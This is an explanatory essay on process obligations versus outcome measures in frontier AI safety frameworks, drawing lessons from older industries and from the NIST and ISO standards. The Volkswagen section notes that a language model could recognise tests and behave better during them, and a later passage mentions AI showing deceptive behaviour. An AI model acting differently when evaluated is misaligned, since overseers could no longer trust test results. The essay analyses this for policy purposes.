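# Process obligations versus outcome measures in frontier AI safety frameworks

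## What separates a process duty from an outcome measure

A *process obligation* is an artificial intelligence company's duty to carry out a safety activity, such as assessing risks, writing a report or appointing a responsible officer, whatever the result. "Test the model for dangerous abilities before release" is one example. An *outcome measure* is a measured quantity to which a rule ties a duty or a target, such as how capable a model is or how often its safeguards fail. The rule "Do not release a model that scores above a set level without a specified protection" depends on an outcome measure. Real documents mix the two, often within one paragraph, so each clause has to be classified separately.

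These rules apply to *frontier AI*. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses the term for general-purpose systems that can do a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. Which systems qualify therefore changes over time, and only a handful of developers have one at any given time. Regulators worry most about severe harms, including help with biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and systems that escape human control.

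A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published document on how it assesses and manages such risks. METR, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluations, introduced the idea in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and twelve had done so by December 2025, according to METR's comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also counts at least twelve, more than double the number a year before. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison have provisions on accountability and on updating the document. Nine set levels of model capability that call for new protections, and eight state conditions under which the company would halt development.

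### Where a rule applies, and how specific it is

Regulators of food, chemicals and pollution had to choose between process duties and outcome measures long before AI companies did, and much of the vocabulary comes from studies of their work. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they intervene. *Technology-based regulation* applies to the firm's actions and specifies the equipment to install or the steps to follow. *Performance-based regulation* applies to the firm's output and sets a required result, leaving the means to the firm. *Management-based regulation* applies to planning and requires the firm to analyse its own hazards, write procedures, monitor and correct, but lets it choose the measures. For a factory that uses a toxic solvent, a regulator could demand a particular extractor hood (technology), cap the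 concentration workers breathe (performance), or require a hazard analysis and a written plan (management).

Management-based rules consist mainly of process obligations. Technology-based rules also belong with process obligations rather than outcome measures, since an inspector can check, for example, that a required ventilation hood is installed without measuring anyone's exposure.

A performance standard requires a result that the government can measure at tolerable cost, or at least a proxy that tracks the result closely. A technology standard requires firms to be similar across sites and stable over time, because otherwise one prescribed fix will not suit them all or will soon stop suiting them. Where neither condition holds, Coglianese and Lazer see a strong theoretical case for management-based regulation, which draws on what firms know about their own operations. They warn that firms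 will probably not implement costly plans unless the regulator can make them take the public goal seriously when planning and then carry the plans out.

Frontier AI fits this case fairly well. The developers are few and build similar systems by similar methods, but they are not stable over time, and their products have no single use. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, call fixed regulatory barriers for AI unrealistic and argue for a management-based approach. Their companion paper, *Regulating Multifunctionality* (2025), argues that a model with many functions presents too many different risks for a uniform prescription, and that performance standards and liability after the fact face monitoring and enforcement problems. The Regulatory Review's *A People-and-Processes Approach to AI Governance* finds the same approach in the EU's AI Act and the 2023 US executive order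 on AI.

If the result is too hard to measure for a performance standard, it is also too hard to measure to tell whether the management-based rule worked. The case for process obligations in AI rests largely on the lack of alternatives, and it weakens as measurement improves.

How specific a rule should be is a separate question. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung et al., 2024) contrasts a 70-mile-an-hour speed limit with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Specific rules give firms certainty and cost less to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and leave firms to interpret them. For frontier AI, the chapter recommends starting mostly with principles, under close supervision, and moving towards rules as knowledge grows. It also notes that some scholars treat "performance-based" and "management-based" as near-synonyms of "principle-based",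 since all three are less specific than detailed rules.

A requirement can be specific or vague whether it governs a process or an outcome. "Evaluate every frontier system for dangerous capabilities before release" is a specific process obligation. "Frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" describes an outcome, but too loosely to measure. Koessler and colleagues report that American aviation regulators, by contrast, set a numerical limit on an outcome: the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

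### From activity to harm

Between a meeting at a company and an injury to a member of the public lie several things that a rule could take hold of. In rough order of closeness to harm:

1. an activity (a team ran tests);
2. a document (the team wrote the tests up);
3. a safeguard's performance (how often attackers get past the filter);
4. a model's capability (what it could help someone do with no filter in the way);
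5. an estimated risk (how likely harm of a given severity is);
6. actual harm.

The middle of the chain is less sequential than the ends because safeguard performance and capability both affect risk, but neither leads to the other. A very capable model with a strong filter may be no more dangerous than a mediocre one with no filter.

Measures closer to harm are more relevant but usually harder to get in time. Koessler and colleagues make this argument about capability and risk. They consider a *risk threshold*, a stated limit on the probability and severity of harm treated as acceptable, the ideal basis for deciding whether a model needs more protection. But because estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, they advise companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then to rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

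A *capability threshold* is a stated level of model ability at which stronger safeguards or other action become due. It measures a hazard, meaning a source of possible harm. Whether anyone gets hurt also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how skilled they are, and how well prepared society is. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example that tight enough controls on materials and DNA synthesis might keep a biological weapon out of reach even of someone with expert advice. A capability threshold therefore lies between a process duty and an outcome measure. It requires a real measurement, unlike a duty to file a report, but it does not measure harm itself.

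Companies also define capability thresholds differently. In the excerpts in METR's comparison, OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help towards known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind asks whether the help would result in additional expected harm "at severe scale", which builds a risk estimate into a capability threshold. The names of thresholds are a poor guide to what they measure. Koessler and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 2023 framework called its capability thresholds "risk thresholds".

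Evaluators cannot observe capability directly either. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, treats a framework as a measurement model, a way of inferring something unobservable (catastrophic risk) from observable evidence (test scores, the results of attacks by hired testers). This raises the standard questions of whether the rating tracks the risk (validity) and whether a different evaluator would arrive at the same rating (reliability). Kasirzadeh was criticising version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has long since replaced, but both questions apply to any threshold of this type.

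A *compute threshold* is based on an input, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is therefore neither a process duty nor an outcome measure, though it is easy to mistake for an outcome measure because it is a number. The EU AI Act puts general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations in its "systemic risk" class, and the 2023 executive order, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at $10^{26}$. Schuett and colleagues describe compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that developers can also raise capability without raising compute, through better data, optimisation techniques or new architectures.

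In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used no more than $10^{26}$ operations. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on verifying compute. Koessler and colleagues recommend using compute only as a first filter, to identify models that deserve a closer look, but even a first filter set at $10^{26}$ operations would not have flagged most of those Claude models.

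Some researchers now want a measure between compute and capability. *Pretraining loss* measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in reply, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but saw drawbacks in basing limits on loss. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems, so two models with equal loss could differ a good deal in what they can do.

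Pachocki's proposal is an *if-then commitment*: if a model can do X, the developer will have safeguard Y in place before going on. The Carnegie paper divides such a commitment into a "tripwire" capability, tests that show whether a model is near it, safeguards that must then exist, and a pause if they are not ready. Part of the appeal is political, because people who expect the dangerous capability soon get protection soon, while people who think it will never arrive expect little to be required beyond testing. The paper also acknowledges limits. Tests will probably never fully rule out that a model has the capability, and the format suits a small number of discrete catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. A voluntary commitment may also include an escape clause that lets the company stop complying if a rival without such a commitment is close to building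 more capable models.

An if-then commitment contains clauses of different kinds. The duty to run the tests is a process obligation, and the condition that triggers a response is a capability threshold. The "then" part may name a safeguard to install or a standard that the safeguard has to meet, or it may leave the response open. Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, set capability levels but let the company choose its response case by case. A law can also impose a process obligation that requires firms to choose their own outcome measures. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, obliges large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes their own thresholds.

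### One duty, written five ways

The Carnegie paper examines the danger of a model that gives expert advice to an untrained person who wants to make a biological or chemical weapon. A lawmaker could write a duty about this danger in at least five ways. The figures in the capability version follow the paper's suggestions, and the other figures are invented.

- As a process duty: before release, the developer shall assess whether the model could give such help, and a named officer shall sign the assessment.
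- As a safeguard-performance target: when an outside team tries to extract such help, no more than 1 attempt in 1,000 shall succeed.
- As a capability threshold: if the model would give a college-educated novice with \$50,000 and six months a better than 10% chance of success, the developer shall not release it until users reliably fail to obtain the help and thieves are highly unlikely to obtain the model.
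- As a risk threshold: the release shall not add more than 0.01 expected successful attacks per year.
- As an incident limit: the developer shall withdraw the model after any attack in which it gave material help.

An inspector checks a process duty by asking for the assessment and the signature and comparing their dates with the release date. A firm can pass this check with a shallow test and a conclusion it had reached beforehand. To object, the regulator would need a standard of quality in the rule and someone on its staff able to apply it, so process duties are easy to enforce only when the regulator enforces them badly. They can still be useful, because a firm that has to look for problems may find one it would rather fix than record.

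An inspector can check the safeguard target by running the attacks again and counting how many succeed. Risk managers call this kind of number a *key control indicator*, while a *key risk indicator* is a sign that the danger itself is growing. The firm's easiest way to meet the target is to tune its filter to the known attacks or hire a mediocre team to carry them out. Kasirzadeh's objection to such testing applies in full, since the result depends on the testers' skill and creativity, and real users may send very different inputs. The firm will also still have met its target of 1 in 1,000 if someone steals the model's *weights*, the numerical parameters that make it work, and strips out its refusals.

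The capability threshold requires evidence about what novices could do. The Carnegie paper describes an ideal test, which would give novices basic equipment, the model and instructions to make a weapon, then compare them with a control group that lacks the model. Nobody should run that experiment, so evaluators use substitutes: laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in, studies in which a human expert plays the part of the model, or, most often, sets of biology and chemistry questions. An inspector can check the scores, how much effort went into eliciting the model's best performance, and whether the safeguards existed on the day of release.

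A model that fails an easy test probably lacks the harder capability, but passing is only weak evidence that the model has it. The evidence therefore becomes less clear as a model nears the threshold, and a firm under commercial pressure can interpret the ambiguity in its own favour. The firm can also put little effort into prompting the model during tests, or set the threshold just above the capabilities of the model it is about to release. The paper proposes a buffer, which would require safeguards once tests suggest the capability is close. This helps, but it creates a new dispute over what counts as close.

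With a risk threshold the inspector reviews a calculation. A crude version multiplies three quantities:

$$\text{expected extra attacks per year} = n \times p \times u$$

Here $n$ is the number of people who try each year, $p$ is the share who get past the safeguards, and $u$ is the amount by which the model's help raises their chance of success. With $n = 20$, $p = 0.01$ and $u = 0.1$, the result is 0.02, twice the limit. If the firm's analysts decide that $n = 5$ is more realistic, the result falls to 0.005 and the release may go ahead, even though the model and its safeguards are the same.

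Other industries use such limits. In British nuclear regulation, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. But reactor engineers have records of how often valves and pumps fail, and nobody has comparable records for $n$. Koessler and colleagues point out that a limit fixed in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable, but also gives the company more reason to find a low risk.

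Of the five, the incident limit seems to measure most directly the harm everyone cares about, but compliance is hard to judge. An inspector would need police findings and the developer's logs to establish whether the model had helped with an attack. Because such attacks are rare, a careless firm can comply for years by luck, and a count of zero is weak evidence of safety. A cynical firm can keep poor logs so that nobody traces an attack to its product. The clause also takes effect only after people have been hurt. Dividing incidents by exposure, such as miles driven or queries served, gives an *incident rate*, which works much better where incidents are common.

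Combining clauses closes some of these gaps. For instance, logs kept for the incident limit record attempts at misuse, which would provide some evidence for $n$ and $p$.

### Three checks for a change in behaviour

A well-drafted clause can still fail to change what a developer does. *Second key update* (2025), a summary of the international report from Australia's Department of Industry, warns that implementation of the companies' frameworks can be mixed. One can test whether a rule changed a developer's behavior by asking whether the developer acted after the trigger was met, whether it took on a burden it would otherwise have avoided, and whether comparable developers without the rule acted differently.

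For a process duty, checking whether action followed takes little more than comparing dates. Some rules deliberately leave out the duty to act, such as a Massachusetts law, described by Coglianese and Lazer, that makes firms draw up plans to reduce their use of toxic chemicals but does not make them follow the plans. Capability thresholds are harder to check because the developer usually judges for itself whether the trigger has been met. If it does not respond, the model may be safe, or the developer may have read the test results generously. A threshold may also feel less binding when a model reaches it than it did when it was written. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a forum post, gives fair warning of this. It imagines triggers that someone might have written in 2020, such as pausing development if AI shows what looks like deceptive behaviour, and argues that models have since met or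 nearly met them. No company signed up to those triggers, so none broke a promise.

The question about cost is needed because firms often have their own reasons to behave well. A food company known for making its customers ill will not last long, as Coglianese and Lazer observe, so clean kitchens are weak evidence that food regulation works. An AI developer likewise has its own reasons to protect its weights from theft and avoid bad publicity. A postponed release or a withheld product is much better evidence that a rule changed what the developer did. However, the question can miss real effects. Coglianese and Lazer also note that a firm may never search for improvements that would benefit both itself and the public, because the search does not look worth the expense. A rule that requires the search can then change the firm's behaviour and leave it no worse off.

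Comparing a developer with other firms is the most informative check, but in frontier AI it is also the hardest to carry out. There are few developers, most of the leading ones have frameworks, and those without tend to differ in other ways as well. Voluntary adoption makes the comparison harder still, because a company that writes down what it already meant to do will follow its own triggers faithfully even though the document has had no effect. Where no outside comparison exists, the next best option is to compare a developer's conduct before and after it adopted the rule, or its treatment of models just inside and just outside the rule's scope.

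## What older industries show about the two kinds of rule

Frontier AI offers few chances to compare a developer under a rule with a similar developer free of it, but older industries offer more. For instance, American states passed pollution laws at different times, so economists can compare a factory in one state with a similar factory elsewhere. The evidence is still thin. *Summary Assessment*, the closing chapter of a study of pipelines and offshore drilling by the US National Academies, finds that systematic research is lacking on which type of rule works under which conditions, and that claims about the merits of each type are too often anecdotal.

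### Planning laws for toxic chemicals

Some of the best evidence for process obligations comes from laws that made factories write plans. In the early 1990s, fourteen American states required industrial plants to study their use of toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce it, without telling them what to install or how much to cut. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants through the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database of self-reported releases. Plants under the planning laws reduced their releases more than other plants did and were more likely to change their production to create less waste. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, report that an early version of the study found regulated plants reduced toxic chemicals by nearly 60,000 pounds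 more than comparable plants.

This is a real change in behaviour, supported by a comparison group. It is less clear whether the plants bore a net cost, since some of the reductions may have paid for themselves through savings the plants had overlooked.

That would also explain why the effect is hard to sustain. Once managers have dealt with the easy problems, the duty to plan gives them little reason to start on the expensive ones. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, the study that the *Summary Assessment* belongs to, cites Bennear's paper among others for the finding that planning becomes a paperwork exercise at some firms over time.

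*The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* (Bui and Kapon, 2011) examined a looser set of state programmes: technical advice, seminars, grants, awards, filing fees and penalties for failing to report. It tracked nearly 6,500 facilities from 1988 to 2003 and estimated the programmes' effect using the different dates at which states adopted them. Annual releases fell by 11% to 15%. Technical advice reduced only releases of chemicals that conventional regulation did not already cover. Fees and reporting penalties affected only releases of chemicals that regulators could easily monitor, which suggests that a duty to report works best when someone could catch a false report.

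Both studies rely on self-reported data from plants. Bui and Kapon also included only facilities required to report every year, so their sample leaves out plants that closed or fell below the reporting threshold.

It is less clear whether numerical targets in the same field changed what firms did, even when firms met them. In its 33/50 programme, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited more than 5,000 companies to cut releases of seventeen chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. Companies reached the final target a year early. But the Clean Air Act also regulated all seventeen chemicals, and Bui and Kapon list two studies that credit the programme with an effect and two that do not. About 300 firms joined a later EPA programme for metal finishers and showed reductions against a 1992 baseline, but the programme began in 1998, and Coglianese and Nash report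 that many of the improvements came before then.

### Hazard analysis in the juice industry

In October 1996, unpasteurised apple juice contaminated with *E. coli* O157:H7 made at least 66 people ill in the western United States and Canada and killed a 16-month-old girl, according to Buzby and Crutchfield's *New Juice Regulations Underway*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) responded with its *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP)* rule (2001). The rule imposes process obligations on producers, who must work out where contamination could enter their process, set a control at each of those points, monitor the controls and keep records.

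Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP*, estimated the rule's effect using federal records of foodborne illness from 1998 to 2008. Their method, difference-in-differences, takes the change in the group a rule covers and subtracts the change in a group it does not cover, which removes trends common to both. They found 462 to 508 fewer juice-related illnesses a year and judged that the benefits compared well with the costs. Outbreak records miss most people who fall ill at home and never learn why, so this reduction cannot be compared directly with FDA's earlier estimate of 16,000 to 48,000 such illnesses a year. Doing so would make the reduction look like only 1% to 3%.

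The study also cannot show that hazard analysis produced the gain, because it compares juice before and after a rule that also contained an outcome measure. As Food Safety Magazine's *Recent FDA Juice HACCP Regulations* recounts, FDA's advisers recommended combining hazard analysis with a "5-log reduction", meaning treatment that leaves no more than 1 in 100,000 of the relevant microbes alive. The final rule included that standard. In *Federal Regulation of Food Safety*, published by the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, a critic who attended a meeting on the rule argues that the solution for juice was pasteurisation and not hazard analysis. Pasteurisation is the obvious way to meet a 5-log standard. If the critic is right, the benefit came from a standard that producers already knew how to meet, and the written plans added little.

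### Certificates and paperwork

ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management systems. An organisation that follows it sets its own environmental goals, assesses its progress and corrects problems, but the standard does not guarantee any particular level of performance. Organisations can hire an outside auditor to certify that they comply.

Andrews and colleagues, whose work Coglianese and Nash summarise, surveyed 3,200 manufacturing facilities in four sectors. They compared facilities that had adopted a formal environmental management system because a customer demanded it with facilities that had neither a system nor a demand for one. Managers in the first group reported more improvement in energy use, recycling, and spills and leaks, but the survey found no significant difference in other aspects of environmental performance. *Which Types of Environmental Management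 Systems Are Related to Greater Environmental Improvements* compares types of system in an international setting and finds that every type was associated with better performance. It also finds that certified ISO 14001 systems were associated with improvement across a wider range of environmental effects, such as those on air and water.

A company run by people who care about pollution is more likely both to seek a certificate and to pollute less, so the certificate may not be what reduces the pollution. One participant at the conference that Coglianese and Nash describe called the management system "an epiphenomenon", a by-product of whatever was driving the improvement. Customer mandates reduce this problem a little, since the supplier did not volunteer. But the survey still relied on managers' own reports, and a manager who has just spent a year installing a system may be inclined to see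 results.

Other firms adopt the documents without changing how they work. According to a National Academies study, offshore oil workers use the term "pencil-whipping" for keeping extensive records of a management system that have little to do with what happens on the platform. The study also describes smaller chemical firms that moved hazardous stock off-site to fall below the quantity at which a risk-planning rule applied. Some stored it in unsafe conditions, so the rule made those chemicals more dangerous.

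### When the product recognises the test

A limit on exhaust emissions is the textbook example of a performance standard. Regulators traditionally checked it by running a car on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's diesel engines could not meet the strict American limit on nitrogen oxides without losing performance, as Resources' *Measuring Fuel Economy and Emissions* explains. Its engineers wrote software that recognised the test from signs such as a steering wheel that never turned. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road.

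Volkswagen's cars passed emissions tests for seven years. Researchers at West Virginia University put measuring equipment in the cars, drove them on ordinary roads, and found that some emitted as much as 35 times the limit. The resulting judgment cost Volkswagen $14.7 billion, according to Coglianese and Nash in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*.

The law already banned such "defeat devices", so the weakness was in the test rather than the rule. The firm could predict the test conditions, and its product could detect them. Regulators had also had a warning in 1998, when EPA sued the leading makers of heavy-duty diesel engines. The engines' control software saved fuel but raised emissions during steady motorway driving, which the official test barely covered. The makers agreed to pay $83 million, then a record for an EPA enforcement action.

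The same failure could occur when AI models are tested before release. Volkswagen needed engineers who were willing to cheat, but a language model that can tell a test from ordinary use could behave better during tests than in ordinary use without anyone at the company intending it.

### When the result takes ten years to appear

New Zealand replaced its prescriptive building rules with a performance-based code in the early 1990s. The code required walls and roofs to keep out water that could cause undue dampness or damage, and left the method to the builder. Many builders chose flat, plaster-like cladding fixed directly to the frame, with no gap behind it for water to drain. Architects favoured roofs with little or no overhang. In the late 1990s, builders also began using untreated framing timber.

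Water entered through small cracks, could not get out, and rotted the timber behind walls that looked sound. By the time owners noticed, many of the building companies had closed, and local councils that had approved the houses faced much of the bill. In 2009, PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated for the government that the problem affected about 42,000 homes and would cost around NZ\$11 billion.

The National Academies attribute the failure of enforcement to standards so vague that regulators could not ensure performance, but vagueness was only part of the problem. Even if the code had set a precise limit on the frame's moisture content ten years after completion, an inspector signing off a new house would have had nothing to measure. The inspector could have checked for a drainage gap and treated timber, but those are technology requirements, which the government brought back after the scandal.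 The old prescriptive rule included knowledge about how to prevent a slow failure, and that knowledge was lost when the outcome standard replaced it.

### A limit that worked

Controls on acid rain show an outcome measure at its best. In 1990 Congress capped the sulphur dioxide that American power stations could emit, with a final limit of 8.95 million tons a year, roughly half their 1980 level. Each ton required a permit, which companies could buy and sell. Plant owners had to install instruments that continuously measured chimney emissions, and they paid an automatic penalty for each ton not covered by a permit. Emissions fell from nearly 16 million tons in 1990 to just under 9 million in 2007, three years before the final limit took effect.

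Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because cheaper rail transport had made low-sulphur coal from Wyoming affordable for more power stations. But the measurement itself was hard to dispute, because it covered the plant's real operation hour by hour, and the quantity measured was a known cause of the harm.

A goal can also work indirectly. In the 1990s, EPA set out to clean up the Charles River in Boston, and water quality improved significantly. Ray and Segerson, whose study Coglianese and Nash also summarise, argue that the goal mattered largely because it drew government inspectors' attention to the river, and that the resulting enforcement actions led to much of the improvement.

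### Targets too small to observe

The emissions limit concerned something power stations did every hour. Aviation and nuclear regulators set numerical goals for events they hope will never happen, so compliance has to be shown in another way.

The aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours came from a rough calculation. Serious accidents were happening about once per million flight-hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse, and assumed that a large aircraft has about a hundred different system failures that could destroy it:

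$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per flight-hour, for each kind of failure}$$

Engineers then work downwards. They list the ways a given catastrophe could come about and draw a *fault tree*, a diagram of which component failures, alone or together, would cause it. Suppose an aircraft loses a vital control function only if two separate computers fail in the same hour. If each fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is

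$$10^{-5} \times 10^{-5} = 10^{-10} \text{ per hour,}$$

which meets the target with room to spare. The supplier therefore gets a requirement of one failure per 100,000 hours. A laboratory can test that: a hundred units running for about four months without a failure would support it with 95% confidence.

No one can test the target for the whole aircraft this way. Under a statistical rule of thumb, showing a rate below $p$ with 95% confidence takes about $3/p$ hours without a failure. For one in a billion, that is three billion flight-hours, or one aircraft flying without a break for about 340,000 years. Regulators therefore accept an analysis instead of test data, and the accuracy of that analysis depends on its assumptions. For example, if 1% of computer failures come from a shared cause, such as a software fault in both units, the chance of losing both rises to about $10^{-7}$, a hundred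 times the limit.

Boeing's 737 MAX shows how much depends on those judgements. Each kind of failure gets a severity class, and only failures in the most severe class have to meet the one-in-a-billion limit. Boeing put unintended activation of a new flight-control function in a lower class, partly because its analysts assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the fault within seconds. The function relied on a single sensor, and faulty sensor data activated it on two flights, in 2018 and 2019. Both crashed, killing 346 people in total. The limit was strict enough, but it did not apply to this failure because of how Boeing had classified it.

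Nuclear regulators also rely on analysis, but the industry's record allows a crude check. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of less than one case of serious core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. By the end of 2011, the world's commercial reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years, and five had melted down: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 3,000 reactor-years. Most of those reactors were never subject to the American benchmark, and a single tsunami caused three of the meltdowns. But the tsunami is also a fair example of a shared cause of failure that analysts can leave out of their calculations.

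### Coglianese's objections and the reply

Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, argues that enthusiasm for performance standards far exceeds the evidence, which remains "largely theoretical and conjectural". His *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017) summarises the dangers. Flexible standards do not end conflict, since companies and environmental groups still take EPA to court over them. Firms can commit fraud, as Volkswagen did. They can also "teach to the test", meeting the letter of the standard in ways that defeat its purpose. Regulators can suffer from tunnel vision, neglecting other goals while they focus on the one they measure.

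His examples of tunnel vision are the most instructive, because the manufacturers did not cheat. American regulators required medicine containers that children could not open. Manufacturers complied, but many adults found the containers so awkward that they left them open, which increased the danger of poisoning. The standard for car air bags at first relied on crash-test dummies the size of an average man, and air bags that passed put children and smaller adults at additional risk. The government eventually also required containers to be easy for adults to open and air bags to pass more sophisticated tests.

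Defenders of performance standards reply that these are faults of bad standards. The Mercatus Center argues that well-crafted performance standards are often more effective and efficient than design standards, because firms can look for the cheapest way to comply. Montgomery and McLaughlin offer principles for deciding when to use performance standards, and present recent actions by the US railroad and aviation regulators as examples of how to switch from design standards. Coglianese concedes that fraud, gaming and tunnel vision can affect any kind of rule. The Volkswagen case even supports the defenders, since the company could have installed any pollution-control equipment a rule required and still used software to turn it down.

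Outcome standards can leave firms less flexibility than their defenders suggest. The National Academies describe how EPA cut the permitted nitrogen oxides from diesel engines by nearly 90% in 2007. Only one technology could meet the new limit at the time, so most manufacturers had to fit catalytic converters, much as if EPA had ordered them to. The defence also depends largely on standards being "well-crafted". A regulator can craft a good standard for sulphur dioxide because it can measure the gas. Coglianese's objections apply most strongly where the regulator cannot define or monitor the result, and advice on drafting does little to solve that problem.

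### Where each kind of rule worked

Process obligations worked best where firms had overlooked cheap improvements and outsiders could see the results. Both conditions held under the planning laws, because plants had rarely looked for ways to reduce their chemical use and the federal inventory made their releases public. Without an outside check, the quality of a plan depends on whether the regulator can judge it.

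Assessing management systems takes skilled staff. The American offshore regulator had about 125 inspectors for more than 2,000 facilities, and most were used to working from checklists, so it turned to private auditors to review the systems. Britain and Norway kept relatively large expert staffs for fewer than 500 facilities between them. Before work begins, British operators must submit a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that an installation is safe enough to operate. Officials then spend days on site watching whether crews follow it. The American pipeline regulator, which also requires management programmes, has struggled to hire and keep people able to assess them, partly because industry pays more. An AI regulator would find this even harder.

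Outcome measures worked best where the harm, or a close cause of it, happened often enough to count, and where the regulator measured it in real use rather than in a rehearsed test. The penalty also had to follow from the measurement without a long dispute over what the number meant. Sulphur dioxide regulation met all three conditions. But Volkswagen's cars were tested in a laboratory rather than in real use, and inspectors applying New Zealand's code had nothing to count until the damage was done.

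No one can confidently judge from the record how well either kind of rule prevents rare disasters, and the National Academies make this point about offshore explosions. They suggest tracking near misses and other precursors. Such data may not reflect the risk of a major accident closely enough to support an enforceable limit, but they can help regulators see whether their rules are having any effect and help operators check their own risk management.

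## Risk-management standards and the attempt to add numbers

Organisations that build or use AI can follow general AI risk-management standards. The best known are a US government framework and two international standards, ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894. All three consist mainly of process obligations and leave each organisation to decide how much risk it will accept. Some researchers have proposed defining acceptable risk numerically.

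### The NIST framework

The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency. NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and is now revising the whole framework. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists the guide's 72 entries under four headings. "Govern" covers policies, roles and training. "Map" covers what a system is for and whom it could affect, "measure" covers testing and monitoring, and "manage" covers what the organisation does about the risks it has found.

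NIST calls these entries "outcomes", but most of them describe an activity or a document. An organisation achieves Govern 2.3 when its executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. It achieves Map 5.1 when it has written down the likelihood and size of each impact it has identified. Such entries would be process obligations if the framework were binding.

A few entries come closer to an outcome measure. Under Map 1.5, the organisation determines and documents its risk tolerance, meaning how much risk it is ready to bear. Measure 2.6 calls for evidence that the system is safe and that its remaining risk does not exceed that tolerance. Under Manage 1.1, the organisation decides whether development or deployment should proceed. Together, these entries describe a risk threshold without giving it a number, so a company that sets a high tolerance will find Measure 2.6 easy to satisfy.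 NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) confirms that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance" and advises organisations without sector guidelines to define a reasonable one.

NIST warns that people can oversimplify or game risk measurements, and Measure 1.1 of its framework asks organisations to record the risks that they will not or cannot measure. It also says the framework may not yet be readily applicable where nobody can settle on a risk tolerance. Catastrophic misuse of frontier models fits that description. The framework's firmest instruction is that, when catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage them. This is an if-then commitment without a measured trigger. NIST adds that using the framework will not by itself give anyone the right incentives.

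### ISO/IEC 42001 and what a certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI *management system*: the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation controls its work on AI. Its requirements are mandatory for any organisation that wants a certificate, and most of those that concern risk are in Clause 6.1:

- Clause 6.1.1 requires criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones.
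- Clause 6.1.2 requires a risk assessment that applies those criteria.
- Clause 6.1.3 requires a plan for treating the risks. The organisation compares its plan with a list of 38 controls in an annex and justifies leaving any of them out.
- Clause 6.1.4 requires an assessment of what the AI system could do to individuals, groups and societies.

Clause 8 requires the organisation to carry out the plans and repeat the assessments at intervals or after significant changes. Clause 9 adds senior management reviews and internal audits, and Clause 10 requires the organisation to correct failures.

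ISO/IEC 23894, also from 2023, is guidance, so auditors do not certify organisations against it. It adapts ISO 31000, a general standard on risk management, to AI. The organisation sets its risk criteria, identifies risks, analyses their likelihood and consequences, compares the results with the criteria, treats the risks that need it, and then monitors and records. Annexes list sources of risk specific to AI and match the steps to stages of an AI system's life cycle.

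ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and the objectives are the organisation's own. A developer could therefore follow every step and still give little weight to a harm that would fall almost entirely on people outside the organisation. The impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 partly corrects this by requiring the organisation to consider effects on those people, but it does not limit how much harm they can be exposed to.

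To award a certificate, an outside auditor reads the organisation's documents, then interviews staff and samples records to check whether the organisation does what the documents describe. The auditor does not have to attack the model's safeguards or measure its capabilities. Two developers with equally capable models can both earn the certificate if they assess, record and review their risks with equal care, even if one accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe each year and the other accepts 1 in 100. The organisation also chooses the scope of its management system, so a certificate may cover its commercial products and leave out its unreleased research models.

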